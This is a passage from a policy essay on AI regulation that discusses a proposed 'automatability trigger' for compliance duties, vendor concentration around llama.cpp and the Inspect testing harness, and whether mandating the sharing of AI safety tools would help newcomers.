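If AI will eventually make compliance cheap, legislators could delay new duties until it does. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes an "automatability trigger", a clause that brings a duty into force only once software can do most of the compliance work. O'Keefe and Frazier place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over how much to regulate AI.

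Their example is a bill that would penalise anyone who exports certain model weights without permission. It would cover a model that cost more than $10 million to train and could make an untrained person 50 percent more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen, or halve the cost of doing so. Developers now rely heavily on human experts to test for this, which a large firm can afford more easily than a small one. Under the trigger, the bill would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found an automated test that met four conditions:

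- It can tell whether the law covers a model.
- It wrongly includes no more than 1 percent of models and wrongly clears no more than 1 percent.
- Every regulated firm can buy it on fair terms for at most $10,000 per model.
- It produces a summary that people can easily check.

The numbers are placeholders, but they show what a small developer would gain. A $10,000 test would be at most 0.1 percent of the training bill. Unlike the existing laws, a trigger would also limit the cost for a firm that had just crossed a revenue threshold.

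The condition on errors may be hard to meet. To show with 95 percent confidence that a test misses fewer than 1 percent of dangerous models, a regulator would have to see it correctly identify about 300 of them in a row. There may never be that many to try it on, so a strict regulator might never bring the law into force, though the Secretary would have some discretion to accept weaker proof. A test that met the condition would also raise false alarms. If it examined 200 models and the law covered two of them, it would probably flag both and about two others.

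O'Keefe and Frazier concede that dangerous abilities might emerge before the tools are ready, in which case the law would start too late. They also list costs that automation can't remove, such as physical security, some testing by people and compulsory waiting periods. The cap in their example applies only to finding out whether the law covers a model. An open-weight developer whose model was covered would still need permission to publish it, however cheap the test was.

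Small developers would also depend on whoever sells the test. O'Keefe and Frazier warn that a few vendors could charge high prices. The leading AI developers may be among those vendors, since they have the strongest models, and a newcomer would then be buying tests from its competitors. The paper suggests subsidies for smaller firms and, where regulators treat use of an approved tool as evidence of compliance, delaying the trigger until several vendors offer one. The three state laws take effect on fixed dates, so a trigger could apply only to duties that legislators add later.

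### Who controls an open tool

Free software can create dependence too. In *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, Lee, Li and Widder (2026) studied llama.cpp, a free program that runs open-weight models on ordinary computers. They analysed the 7,681 changes its maintainers accepted between March 2023 and March 2026, and identified contributors' employers where they could.

Independent contributors wrote about 65 percent of the changes to llama.cpp in the earliest quarters and about 30 percent by 2026. In February 2026 the core team joined Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models. Hugging Face had already helped write the code that downloads models from its site and converts them into the format llama.cpp reads. Users can still get models elsewhere, but the easiest route goes through Hugging Face's site and follows its conventions.

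Hardware companies also shaped llama.cpp. Nvidia's share of the changes to its code for Vulkan, a standard for running software on any maker's graphics chips, rose from almost nothing to about half by 2026. Nvidia's changes included a feature that works only on its own chips. Its smaller rivals AMD and Moore Threads also gained, by adding thin layers of code that let their chips run software written for Nvidia's.

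Lee and colleagues show who had influence over the project, but they do not measure whether users paid more or rivals lost sales. The code remains free to copy, so a dissatisfied group could start its own version, but it would have to maintain that version, and few companies do such work without a direct interest. Among the model families with at least five accepted changes, the typical developer contributed nothing to the code that runs its own models.

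Inspect is in a stronger position because a government institute maintains it and other organisations contribute. But its users give up some control, which Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* lists as a drawback, along with a design less suited to Apollo's needs. Dependence on Inspect's maintainers would become more serious if regulators came to expect its logs, because the maintainers' design choices would then affect what every developer had to submit. A common results format that works with any harness would reduce this risk.

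### What a duty to share would add

Developers have less reason to withhold a test harness than banks had to withhold customer data, since a harness does not attract customers and improves when outsiders contribute. Companies and governments have already released harnesses, sandboxes and a general-purpose filter without being legally required to, so a mandate to share such tools would add little.

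A mandate could cover companies' private tools, such as their best classifiers and their unpublished tests for dangerous abilities. OpenAI has published safety policies for teenage users but says they don't include all of its internal ones. Newcomers would value this private material most, but forced sharing would cause problems. A classifier tuned to one company's users may work poorly for another's. Some tools would be dangerous to publish. O'Keefe and Frazier note that a malicious developer could use an automated test for pathogen engineering to train a model in that skill. A company would also have less reason to pay for its best filter if it had to give it to rivals, which is the problem that exclusivity solves for drug trials.

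A duty to publish code does not require anyone to maintain it, and llama.cpp's difficulty was paying for maintenance. Lee and colleagues recommend public funding, modelled on an American programme for open-source software. They also recommend requiring companies that release large open models to supply code that runs them on more than one maker's chips. For AI testing, public funding looks more promising than compulsory sharing, since AISI already maintains a tool that both governments and private testers use. Legislators could also require regulators to accept results from any well-documented tool. Regulators would have to do some extra checking, but a newcomer could use free software without tying its compliance to one maintainer.
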